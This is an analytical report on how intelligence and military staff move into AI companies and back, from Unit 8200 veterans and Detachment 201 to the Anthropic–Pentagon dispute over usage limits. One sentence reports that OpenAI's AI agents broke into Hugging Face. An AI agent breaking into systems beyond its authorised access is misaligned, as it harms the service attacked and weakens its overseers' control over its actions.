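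Yossi Sariel had a more senior intelligence career than any of these founders. He commanded Unit 8200, Israel's main signals-intelligence unit, at the time of the Hamas attack of October 2023. In February 2026 he and a partner registered an AI company called Alma Labs, which makes AI teaching tools for middle schools, according to The Yeshiva World's *Commander During Oct. 7 Massacre Launches AI Firm Seeking Government Contracts* (2026). His knowledge of interception is of no use for that work, so the proliferation risk is lower than his former post might suggest. The company was already talking to several Israeli government offices, where his contacts may help, and could become the only supplier in some fields.

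Sariel also sits on the board of Decart AI, another start-up. A tally of former Unit 8200 commanders in AI would count him twice, and neither entry would be evidence that any intelligence capability had spread.

### Are technical moves rare or just hard to see?

In August 2026, the Revolving Door Project, an American group that campaigns against corporate influence on government, published the largest count of such moves. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* lists more than 100 former senior staff of the Biden administration who now work in the AI industry. OpenAI had 22 of them, Anthropic 14, Meta nine and Palantir three, and more than half worked elsewhere in the industry.

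The researchers searched for former officials who work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and the scope of each person's work, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They defined the industry broadly to include chip makers, lobby groups, investors in AI start-ups and consultants with AI clients. An adviser to a venture capital fund can therefore count the same as a lab employee.

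The group openly wants to keep these people out of senior posts in a future Democratic administration, so it tracks only Biden's officials. That leaves out Driscoll and Ball, who served under Trump. It has a separate list for Trump's people, the Revolving Door Project's "AI Villains Tracker". The group checked the names against records and asks for corrections, so its campaigning purpose doesn't make them wrong. But the list covers only people who joined the industry, so it can't show whether officials went there more often than to banks, universities or law firms.

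The list also consists mostly of policy staff. OpenAI recruited from the White House and the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments, and all nine recruits at Meta came from the State Department or the White House. The group's newsletter names 13 of the former officials at the four companies. Three had worked at the Defense Department, and the newsletter describes none as having come from an intelligence agency. Thomas Puppi, now at Palantir, came closest to an operational programme, as the Pentagon's director for cyber plans and operations.

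This method would miss most technical staff. An engineer who spent five years at the NSA has no senior title and may not be allowed to say much about the job. Companies also have little reason to announce such a hire. Announcing a former Army secretary can reassure customers and politicians, but a former agency programmer's name would mainly interest foreign intelligence services. Li and colleagues' map of AI workers' moves doesn't fill this gap, because it leaves out government agencies.

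Even so, technical staff probably rarely move from the security services into building AI models. States have trained many of the world's best hackers, but the AI labs themselves trained the best builders of large models, with more computing power and higher pay than any agency could offer. A spyware vendor that hires from Unit 8200 gets skills that are scarce elsewhere, but a lab that hires a government machine-learning engineer often gets someone less experienced than its own staff.

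Hacking is probably the exception. Labs need people who can find flaws in software, both to defend their networks and to test how dangerous their models are at finding such flaws. Intelligence agencies are an obvious place to recruit them. If these recruits help to train a model, millions of users could draw on some of their judgement. That kind of proliferation would be more worrying than anything Driscoll is likely to do, and it would leave almost no public trace.

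One attempt to recruit a whole technical team became public because the people approached talked to a journalist. In spring 2025, pressure from Elon Musk's cost-cutting programme, DOGE, led about 30 staff to resign from the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon team of engineers, data scientists and security experts. An Emirati general then offered to hire all of them to work on AI for his country's armed forces, according to Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI*.

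The general had first asked a Pentagon liaison office for the team leader's details, and the office raised no objection. He met two of the staff in a Washington hotel and brought the head of an Abu Dhabi company launched by G42, the AI group to which some of DarkMatter's hackers had moved. Both Americans had worked on classified projects, including for Task Force Lima. The general wanted people who knew how armed forces use AI and could set up a similar service from scratch.

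None of the former staff who spoke to Zero Day wanted the job. One was uncomfortable about working for a foreign government, especially an undemocratic one, but said some colleagues from health and public-safety projects were considering it. Others had heard from recruiters who wouldn't name their country or who offered to double their old salary. One company claimed to be British, but nobody could trace it. Hiring a team that already works well together would have repeated the DarkMatter case, with AI in place of phone exploits, and could have given the Emirates much more than any of the famous recruits has given OpenAI.

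### Do these hires make the labs safer?

Former FBI and CIA officers know how foreign intelligence services approach employees and which requests for access need checking, and an AI lab would be slow to learn this on its own. A thief who copied a lab's model weights would spread far more capability than any single recruit could by changing jobs. If a former officer prevents one such theft, hiring them will have reduced proliferation far more than it could plausibly have increased it.

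No public evidence yet shows that hiring intelligence veterans protects AI labs from spies. A lab that has caught no spies may be well defended or may have missed them. The man who stole Trenchant's exploits was himself an intelligence veteran, which is a discouraging precedent. Experience against human spies also doesn't cover newer threats, such as a lab's own AI agents. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face when Nakasone had been on the company's board for two years.

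Hiring at home might also keep people from going abroad, as the Western programmes for Soviet weapons scientists were meant to do. The Defense Digital Service case gives this argument only modest support. None of the former staff interviewed wanted the Emirati job, though some of their colleagues were considering it. The Revolving Door Project accepts that Trump's cuts may have forced out officials who had planned to stay, but argues that they could have found jobs outside AI and lobbying.

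Critics mostly worry about influence. An official who hopes for a job at a company may favour it while in office, and can later use old contacts to win it contracts or lighter rules. Driscoll's move raises the first concern. As Army secretary he pushed the military to buy commercial software instead of commissioning its own, and OpenAI sells commercial software. There may have been good reasons for the policy, and nobody has shown that he favoured OpenAI. But when an official joins a likely beneficiary two months after leaving office, the public can't easily check whether the prospect of a job influenced his decisions.

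Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told Rogelberg that OpenAI hires senior officials to strengthen its relationship and business with the government. This is ordinary commercial behaviour, and the companies also pay for influence directly. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.88 million on federal lobbying, including payments to outside firms, and Anthropic spent $5.07 million. Anthropic spent more partly because of Trump's order to end its contracts, which preceded most of that period.

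Edward Snowden, who leaked the NSA's surveillance files in 2013, called Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth" (Roytburg, 2024, *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI’s decision*). Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* objected that OpenAI was using safety to justify the appointment after senior staff had left over its neglect of safety. No evidence has emerged that Nakasone's seat gives the NSA access to users' conversations, though Snowden's fear is understandable given what the agency used to collect.

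Some people hold several positions at once, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. Joseph Larson runs OpenAI's government business while serving as an intelligence colonel in the Marine Corps Reserve. He is also lead independent director of Arkenstone, according to Intelligence Community News' *Arkenstone names Joseph Larson as lead independent board director*. Even if he keeps the three roles separate, an outsider would struggle to know whose interests he has in mind when he tells the government that it needs a closer relationship with frontier labs.

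The Revolving Door Project wants to keep senior people from the AI industry out of the next Democratic administration, especially out of jobs in AI policy and procurement. This seems sensible for procurement, because plenty of people who have never worked at a lab can run a fair tender. But it could deprive the government of expertise in AI policy, because many of the people who understand frontier models best have worked at a lab. A similar rule under Biden would have excluded Christiano if it had counted past jobs.

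## How do AI firms' staff end up working for the military?

Joseph Larson runs OpenAI's government business while serving as a reserve colonel. Armed forces that want AI skills have good reason to like such arrangements, because they can't match a frontier lab's pay and a specialist who left her job to enlist would soon fall behind her former colleagues. The United States, Israel and China have each found ways to use the skills of people who stay at their companies.

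### American executives in uniform

In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels. Shyam Sankar was chief technology officer of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth had the same job at Meta, and Kevin Weil was OpenAI's chief product officer. The fourth, Bob McGrew, had been OpenAI's chief research officer and was advising another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. They formed a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. Axios' *Tech's dance with the Pentagon speeds up* (2025) dates the idea for the unit to before Donald Trump's second term.

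The Army used a direct commission, which makes a civilian an officer without years in the lower ranks. Baker (2026) points out in *Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* that most officers need more than a decade to reach lieutenant colonel. The military often commissions doctors and chaplains this way, but they go through a version of boot camp and the executives do not. Members of Detachment 201 can work remotely and must serve at least 112 hours a year.

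Pay is very unlikely to be the attraction. A part-time lieutenant colonel earns roughly $10,000 a year, according to Military.com's *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), and Sankar, who sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock in 2024, promised to give his pay to a soldiers' charity. Access may matter more, because lieutenant colonel is often the lowest rank that gets someone into a meeting at the Pentagon, and the work brings regular contact with senior Army leaders. The nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com strongly supported bringing technical talent into uniform, but nearly all criticised how the Army had done it.

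The conflict-of-interest rules looked thin at first. An Army spokesman promised firewalls between the executives and their companies, and said the unit would work on broad matters such as recruiting and training technical staff, not on big purchases (Breaking Defense, *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve*, 2025). Two weeks later, Military.com reported that the four executives would not step aside from their companies' business with the Pentagon, and found almost no systematic oversight.

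A year later, the Army described stricter rules to DefenseScoop (*Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201*, 2026). Members must disclose their finances confidentially, take ethics training every year and stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. The Army carries out a legal review of each task, and members may not help choose suppliers. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, said that Sankar can't deal with any AI programme as a reservist and had helped manage talent instead.

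Both accounts may be right. The Army's rules limit what Sankar does as an officer, but at Palantir he can still sell software to the Pentagon. The rules also do little about what members learn. An officer who hears generals discuss the drones they fear most will have a good idea of what the Army wants to buy next, even if he takes no part in buying it.

Critics quoted by MeriTalk compared the appointments to "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox". They were worried about the executives' shared interest in the military adopting AI, which is harder to deal with than one company's interest in a contract. The Army can exclude Sankar from a decision between Palantir and a rival, but nearly everyone in the unit stands to gain if it advises the Army that a task needs AI. Stricter rules would also have a drawback, because they would keep the executives from working on the technology they were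 recruited from.

The Army says the first four influenced its work on munitions supply chains, industrial investment, autonomous systems and defence against drones. Miller said the executives helped the Army place software developers inside operational units such as the 4th Infantry Division, and apply methods from self-driving cars to robots that fly or go to sea. Placing developers in units closely resembles Palantir's practice of sending engineers to work beside customers, and someone who has run such a scheme for years could explain its pitfalls in a few days. Fourteen days a year is far too short to teach anyone to build a self-driving system, so the help with robots was probably advice on what to try. All these results were reported by the Army, which has given few details.

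Three more executives joined in June 2026: the chief technology officers of the internet company Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, a former Reddit executive who earlier co-founded Facebook's AI research lab. The Army has cut the time needed to bring in such specialists from more than 18 months to about six months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026).

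The Navy has started a similar unit. *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline* (Harper, 2026) reports that it combines 15 existing reservists who have jobs in Silicon Valley with ten founders and chief executives, chosen from about 300 applicants. Ben Kohlmann, the Navy official responsible for reserve affairs, wants people who "go in and out of government" and keep their place in the private sector. The skills the Navy asked for include offensive cyber operations. This deserves more attention than the executives' ranks, because a founder who learned how the Navy breaks into networks could take that knowledge back to her own company.

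### Engineers on classified networks

Company engineers who support AI models on military networks probably pass on more skill than Detachment 201, which gets most of the publicity. Many are forward-deployed engineers, who work alongside a customer and adapt the product to its needs. They remain company employees, but they need a security clearance if the network is classified. A clearance is a government's permission to see secret information, granted after an investigation.

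*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon for up to $200 million. The uses ranged from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military AI at the University of Cambridge, told Biddle that under the terms, engineers work "in lockstep" with the Pentagon on systems for surveillance, targeting and killing. Many of the documents are heavily redacted, and the contracts record what the companies promised, which may differ from what their engineers later did.

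In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI describes its arrangement for classified networks. Its models run in the cloud under safety controls that OpenAI operates. Security-cleared engineers help the government use the models, and cleared safety researchers stay "in the loop". These staff also help OpenAI check that the Pentagon respects limits such as the ban on mass domestic surveillance. The agreement does not cover the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which would need a separate agreement.

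The military can come to depend on AI firms' staff. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that Anthropic had become "deeply embedded" in the department while its rivals had been slower to provide forward-deployed engineers. Ma (2026) reports in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that Michael was alarmed to find the department had no alternative supplier ready.

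The Pentagon then had to replace Anthropic after a dispute over limits on military use of the company's models. In September 2026, just over six months after the president's order, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models. The work on Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department could therefore replace what Anthropic's engineers had provided within months, partly because other companies also had strong models and because Palantir, which builds much of Maven, stayed. Michael led the change and had reason to call it a success, but a failure in such a widely used system would be hard to hide.

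### Executives in Pentagon posts

Michael came from the technology industry, where he had been a senior executive at Uber. As under secretary for research and engineering, he has great influence over which companies' staff work on classified networks. After becoming alarmed about Anthropic, he contacted OpenAI, and the Pentagon brought in xAI and pursued Google.

Other senior officials have similar backgrounds. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) names Michael Obadal, who came from Anduril to become under secretary of the Army, and Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, who co-founded a private equity firm that invests heavily in companies with Pentagon contracts. Unlike the reservists, these officials work full time for the government. They can teach it how technology companies set prices and negotiate, but probably not how to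 train a model.

The Pentagon has also tried to hire people from finance, technology and defence companies for a new contracting office, at up to $438,000 a year. In July 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) published a letter objecting that the recruits might gain special access to decision-makers, and that nothing seemed to stop them from acting in their own financial interest. Salaries that high should attract people who know how investors value a company, and the government needs that knowledge to lend to companies or invest in them. The recruits could later use what they had learned about the Pentagon's plans when investing for someone else.

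More junior staff can join through the US Tech Force, which the government's personnel office announced in December 2025. It aimed to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year terms at agencies that include the Pentagon. More than twenty technology companies signed up as partners. They can nominate staff for a period in government, and they agreed to consider the programme's graduates for jobs. Two years is long enough to learn how an agency works, but someone who returns to a frontier lab may find that her old team has replaced most of the methods she knew.

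### People who go round more than once

Some of these careers make it hard to distinguish state staff from company staff. Dan Driscoll was Army secretary when he swore in the second group of Detachment 201 officers in June 2026. By November he was at OpenAI, the former employer of two officers from the first group. Rogelberg describes his appointment as part of the company's wider move towards defence work. Cameron Stanley went from Maven to Amazon and back to the Pentagon.

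The reservists change companies too. Weil has left OpenAI, and a photo caption in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists places him at Meta. McGrew worked at Palantir before OpenAI. An officer who advises the Army while employed by one company may therefore take what he learned to another, and the matters he has to avoid change the day he starts the new job. The Army can handle this under its rules if he tells its lawyers promptly, but it can't make him forget a discussion that posed no conflict when he took part in it.

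### Israel's reservists

Most former conscripts in Israel can be called back for reserve duty for years after they leave. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, the army called up about 300,000 people, many of whom worked for technology companies. Engineers could end up working on military projects that their companies had not approved or did not even know about.

In March 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 had been building a large language model from intercepted Palestinian phone calls and text messages. The unit wanted a tool like ChatGPT that could answer questions about the people it was watching and help analysts search a huge store of recordings. Commercial models were better at formal written Arabic than at the dialects spoken on the phone, because few transcripts of such calls are online. Unit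 8200 had the calls but was short of people who had trained large models.

The reservists helped supply that experience. According to the reporters' sources, they included specialists who normally worked at Google, Meta and Microsoft. Ori Goshen, a founder of the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, told +972 that some of his employees had worked on the project during their reserve duty. The following month, the New York Times reported that Unit 8200 had set up an innovation centre called the Studio to match such experts with AI projects.

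The model's existence is well supported. Three former intelligence officials confirmed it to the reporters, and a former military technologist who said he had overseen the work had already described it at a public conference in Tel Aviv. It is less clear what the reservists did from day to day and whether analysts have used the finished model. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, about a year after the call-up, so the experienced recruits did not produce a quick result.

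The army would not discuss the model with the Guardian, and said only that it uses various intelligence methods against hostile organisations. Google told The New York Times that it has employees who do reserve duty in several countries, and that their work as reservists is not connected to the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. Google's answer is partly fair, because an employer doesn't choose what the army does with a reservist, but some of the experience those reservists brought to the army came from Google's own projects.

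Unit 8200 would probably have got such a model eventually without the reservists. It trains capable engineers of its own, and it could have hired a company like AI21 or adapted an open-weight model. The reservists most likely saved it time during a war, when time mattered greatly to both the army and the people under surveillance. Using reservists also let the unit avoid showing its recordings to an outside company.

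### China's contractors and universities

China's military can get AI skills without anyone joining it, because it buys from companies and universities under a policy called military-civil fusion. The best evidence comes from procurement notices. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a September 2025 study by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts the military awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 suppliers it identified, 338 had won at least two contracts, and nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. Large state defence companies and universities with long military ties also won many contracts.

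These notices show that a supplier won work, but not which of its staff did it, whether the product was any good, or whether anyone taught soldiers to build the next one. They also leave out secret contracts, so if the most sensitive work goes to the state companies, civilian suppliers may seem more important than they are.

People can easily mistake a possible military tie for an established one, as the case of DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, shows. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of its researchers in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, a Hoover Institution study of April 2025. Of the 201 researchers whose histories they could establish, more than half had never studied or worked outside China, and about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. The study is good evidence that China can train first-rate AI researchers at home, but not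 that they work for the army. Several of China's best engineering universities do military research, but a degree from one of them doesn't show that a graduate took part in it.

A US official went further, telling Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services, and that military procurement records mentioned the company more than 150 times. But DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so a military unit or one of its suppliers can run them without contacting the company. Some of those mentions may reflect close cooperation and others a free download. A 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and the government has limited some AI researchers' foreign travel. These powers let the state press for help, but they don't prove that DeepSeek's staff have given it.

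The evidence is much firmer for i-SOON, a hacking contractor in Shanghai. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of its internal files online, including staff chats, contracts and product manuals. The files showed that i-SOON, a private company, worked for China's police, its intelligence service and, to a lesser extent, its military. American prosecutors charged eight i-SOON employees and two police officers in March 2025. According to the indictment, i-SOON billed between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and trained police to hack without its help.

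That training passed on know-how without anyone changing jobs. The know-how also moved in the opposite direction from most of the spyware histories, because i-SOON's founder, Wu Haibo, had come from a 1990s group of amateur hackers and not from a state programme. But i-SOON sold hacking, mostly to the police, so its files contain little about how AI researchers deal with the army.

### What comes back to the company

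Israeli reserve duty seems the most likely of these routes to carry know-how in both directions. A specialist who spends three months on a military project works on it for about 500 hours, more than four times the yearly minimum for Detachment 201, and then returns to her old team. She can't take the recordings or the model with her, but she can remember which methods worked on badly recorded speech in a dialect with little written text, which a company that makes voice assistants could use. None of the reports on the Arabic model shows that such knowledge reached a company's products, though it would be hard to spot because neither she nor her employer would have reason to mention it.

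Secondment and contract work usually bring less know-how back to AI firms through their staff. A Tech Force recruit may be gone for two years, and a cleared engineer may spend years on government projects with little contact with the teams that train her company's next model. Contract work does give a company feedback on its product. OpenAI says its safety and alignment researchers will "help improve systems over time" as part of its Pentagon agreement. This is the clearest statement by any of these companies that it expects to learn from military work, although it describes a plan rather than a result. The researchers can make such improvements without disclosing secrets. For example, a researcher who has seen a model misread an intelligence report can write an unclassified test for the same mistake, and every later customer gets a slightly better model.

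The evidence that companies gained anything from Detachment 201 is mostly the timing of their deals. Meta announced its partnership with Anduril to make headsets for soldiers shortly before Bosworth took his oath, and OpenAI announced a $200 million Pentagon contract within days of the ceremony. But such deals take months to negotiate. Anthropic, Google and xAI also got contracts worth up to $200 million that summer without having an executive in the unit, so OpenAI evidently didn't need Weil's commission to win its contract.

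The Chinese contractor i-SOON kept what it learned and looked for more buyers. Prosecutors said it dealt with at least 43 police and intelligence bureaus, and sometimes hacked targets on its own initiative and then tried to sell what it had stolen. A contractor like this can spread a technique to dozens of offices faster than those offices could by exchanging staff. But the bureaus all belonged to one state, so this is a weaker case of proliferation than a spyware vendor that sells to many states.

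By the same test, Unit 8200's Arabic model looks like an important gain in capability but a limited case of spread, because one army that already intercepted the calls became better at searching them. The spread would be wider if the reservists took their skills back to Google, Meta and Microsoft, which have customers almost everywhere. Those customers would most likely get better Arabic speech recognition, which is useful to hospitals and to any police force with its own recordings.

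## Do people carry norms as well as skills?

An engineer who returns to Google from reserve duty in Unit 8200 has spent months among people for whom intercepting phone calls is ordinary work. She may now find it more ordinary herself, or she may be determined to keep her company away from it. Several AI companies relaxed their rules on military work in the same years that they hired former officials, but the dates of the best-known changes are mostly evidence against the idea that the officials brought the looser rules with them.

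### What would count as a norm moving

Staff carry a norm with them if they apply a rule from their old workplace that the new one lacked, and their new colleagues adopt it. The rule might concern acceptable targets, as when members of Project Raven who objected to collecting Americans' data helped write rules for handling it. It might also concern secrecy, since a former intelligence officer may expect people to know only what their task requires, while a researcher from a university expects to publish.

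It is harder to judge whether people carry norms about human control of weapons. Pentagon policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not always require a person to approve each shot. An engineer who has worked under that policy could reasonably think it a sufficient safeguard, while a colleague who hasn't may want an outright ban on autonomous weapons. If the colleague comes to agree with the engineer, a norm has spread, even though the company's published rules may not change.

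Most of the evidence is about written policies, because they are much easier to observe than opinions. When a company hires security veterans and relaxes its policy, the veterans may have argued for the change. The company may instead have decided first and then hired people who suited the decision, or money and government pressure may have led to both the hiring and the new policy. Dates can rule out the veterans' influence if they arrived too late, but an early arrival is only weak evidence that they caused the change.

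### OpenAI's ban on military use

In January 2024, OpenAI deleted its ban on using its models for warfare and did not announce the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026). The company kept a rule against using its models to develop weapons or harm people.

| Date | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| May 2021 | Will Hurd, a former CIA officer and congressman, joins the board |
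| 2023 | Hurd leaves the board |
| January 2024 | The company drops its ban on military use |
| February 2024 | Katrina Mulligan joins |
| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins the board |
| December 2024 | The company agrees to work with Anduril on defence against drones |
| June 2025 | The Pentagon awards it a contract worth up to $200 million |
| February 2026 | It agrees to supply models for classified networks |

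Neither Mulligan nor Nakasone could have caused the January change from inside the company. But recruiting a senior official takes time, and OpenAI was probably already talking to Mulligan when it rewrote the policy. That is consistent with OpenAI having decided to seek government work and needing someone who knew how to get it. OpenAI said at the time that it was already working on cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and wanted to make clear that such work was allowed.

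Hurd complicates this a little, because he had sat on the board for about two years before the change, though no public evidence connects him with it. Even if two well-known recruits are ruled out, other people with security backgrounds might have argued for the change earlier.

Quartz's *How Big Tech learned to love America's military* attributes the shift to money. Training large models costs hundreds of millions of dollars, consumers don't pay enough to cover it, and military work "may be essential for survival". That seems too strong for OpenAI, whose annual revenue was running at about $10 billion when it won the 2025 contract. Even the full $200 million would have been roughly 2% of that. The government's goodwill on regulation, power supply and chip exports was probably worth more to the company than the contract.

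Mulligan and Nakasone both held their roles throughout OpenAI's military work from mid-2024 onwards. They may have influenced which projects the company took and on what terms, and the terms of the 2026 agreement contain some hints of that.

### Google's weapons pledge

Google's best-known rule on military work came from pressure by its own staff. In 2018 they learned that the company was helping the Pentagon's Project Maven to analyse drone footage. Almost 5,000 signed petitions against the contract and dozens resigned, according to Quartz, though press reports at the time put the resignations at about a dozen. Google let the contract lapse and published AI principles that ruled out work on weapons and on surveillance that breaks international norms. The Pentagon found other suppliers for Maven.

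On 4 February 2025 Google removed both of those promises, after years of moving towards defence work. In 2022 it had set up a separate company to sell to American government bodies, hired Karen Dahut, a former naval officer, from the defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton to run it, and won a share of a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $9 billion. Dahut arrived more than two years before Google changed its principles, so she could have influenced the change. But Google created the company before it hired her, so she did not make the decision to pursue government customers.

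Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, publicly defended the change. Neither was a security veteran. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. When Hassabis and his co-founders sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, they reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. Hassabis was still in the same job eleven years later when he defended a different rule, so a change of leadership at DeepMind does not explain why his position changed.

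The timing suggests that politics contributed. Google relaxed its rules two weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, and its rivals had already relaxed theirs. The Midas Project, a non-profit that tracks such policies, counted about 30 significant changes at the main AI companies between 2023 and mid-2025, Quartz reported. When so many companies relax their rules around the same time, a shared cause is more likely than a persuasive recruit at each one.

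### Staff who objected

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its AI for classified work, and on 1 May the Pentagon named it among eight companies with such agreements (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*, 2026). About 600 employees had reportedly opposed the deal. Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, said he spent months pressing for stronger restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance before he resigned (Kanchwala, *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'*, July 2026).

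Sofia Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity through the grid more efficiently, left in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) recounts that she began to doubt the company when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. She stopped work the day after Google announced the Pentagon deal, using sick leave and holiday. In a farewell letter, she urged colleagues to "stay human".

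Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) says the BBC spoke to several others who had resigned from DeepMind or were leaving. Wolman's *Google deepens its ties with the army* (2026), a Hebrew account of the same report, adds that many staff were afraid to speak because their contracts forbid public criticism of the company. Google says that all its contracts follow its AI principles, including human oversight, and that Nimbus is not meant for military work relevant to weapons or intelligence. The objectors doubt that anyone can check the oversight at critical moments.

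The 2026 protest was much smaller than the one in 2018, and Google kept the contract. Some staff had probably come to accept military work, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine. Others may have kept the same opinions but learned to keep quiet after Google dismissed about 50 people, by the organisers' count, following sit-ins against Nimbus in April 2024. The number of signatures on a petition doesn't show how many staff were in each group.

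Resignations may also weaken the norm at the company people leave. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, which removes the critics most likely to reverse it. Turner had been arguing for restrictions from inside DeepMind before resigning, and others there would now have to make that case.

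Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of a company's 1,000 staff would refuse to work on weapons. Sixty of them leave for a rival that has 300 staff, 30 of whom feel the same way. The share of objectors falls from 10% to about 4% at the first company and rises from 10% to 25% at the rival. The industry has as many objectors as before, but a military customer can now buy from the first company with less trouble and avoid the rival.

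Anthropic is the closest real example of this. Its founders left OpenAI over safety in 2020 and 2021, and took with them the belief that a developer should limit what people do with its models. About three years later, OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. Nobody can say whether it would have kept the ban if they had stayed, and they were never pacifists, since Anthropic later supplied the Pentagon. But they did carry a norm to a new company, and that norm hurt the company early in 2026.

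It is less clear whether the people leaving DeepMind will take their norms to another AI company. In her letter, Liguori rejects the race to build general-purpose AI altogether, so joining a rival lab would do little to address her objection. Her departure also hasn't deprived the military of any special skill, because she worked on power grids.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under fairly permissive terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract.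 Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for the first, and that Congress had written surveillance law without foreseeing what AI could do with information about Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

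Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would either use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the second treated it as a danger.

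Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the label and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement that evening.

OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two red lines and has a third, against high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. Yet its contract allows "all lawful purposes" and bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that keeping its models in the cloud, and off drones, makes its safeguards stronger in practice.

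The two companies' positions on surveillance were closer than the outcome suggests. Anthropic wanted an explicit ban on collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including location and browsing data bought from brokers, and the Pentagon refused (Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026)). The first version of OpenAI's deal covered only "unconstrained" monitoring of private information. After a public backlash, OpenAI and the Pentagon agreed on extra wording that rules out "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including through purchased data, though it had not been formally signed when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported it. Within days, the Pentagon had offered OpenAI something close to what it had denied Anthropic, although a former Pentagon official told The Intercept that a similar qualifier in the text, "intentionally", was a "get out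 of jail free card".

The clash was therefore largely about who sets the limits. Anthropic relied on its own judgement of what its models could safely do, while OpenAI mostly tied its limits to existing law and the Pentagon's rules, which a defence official could accept without conceding anything to a company.

Former officials may well have helped OpenAI to see this. Its contract cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons. Sasha Baker, now at OpenAI, was then second in command of the Pentagon office responsible for it. This is the best hint that a recruit brought a specific norm with her. But any Pentagon lawyer would have proposed the same directive, and no public record shows who at OpenAI suggested what.

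Baker and Mulligan both spoke at a staff meeting on the day of the deal. Goldman reported that one of them said relations with Anthropic had broken down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. Staff also heard that foreign surveillance had been the hardest issue for OpenAI's leadership, and that national-security officers say they "can't do their jobs" without it. A norm could pass from an agency to a company when someone with experience tells uneasy colleagues, as here, that a practice is necessary. Goldman doesn't say who made the point about surveillance or whether it persuaded anyone.

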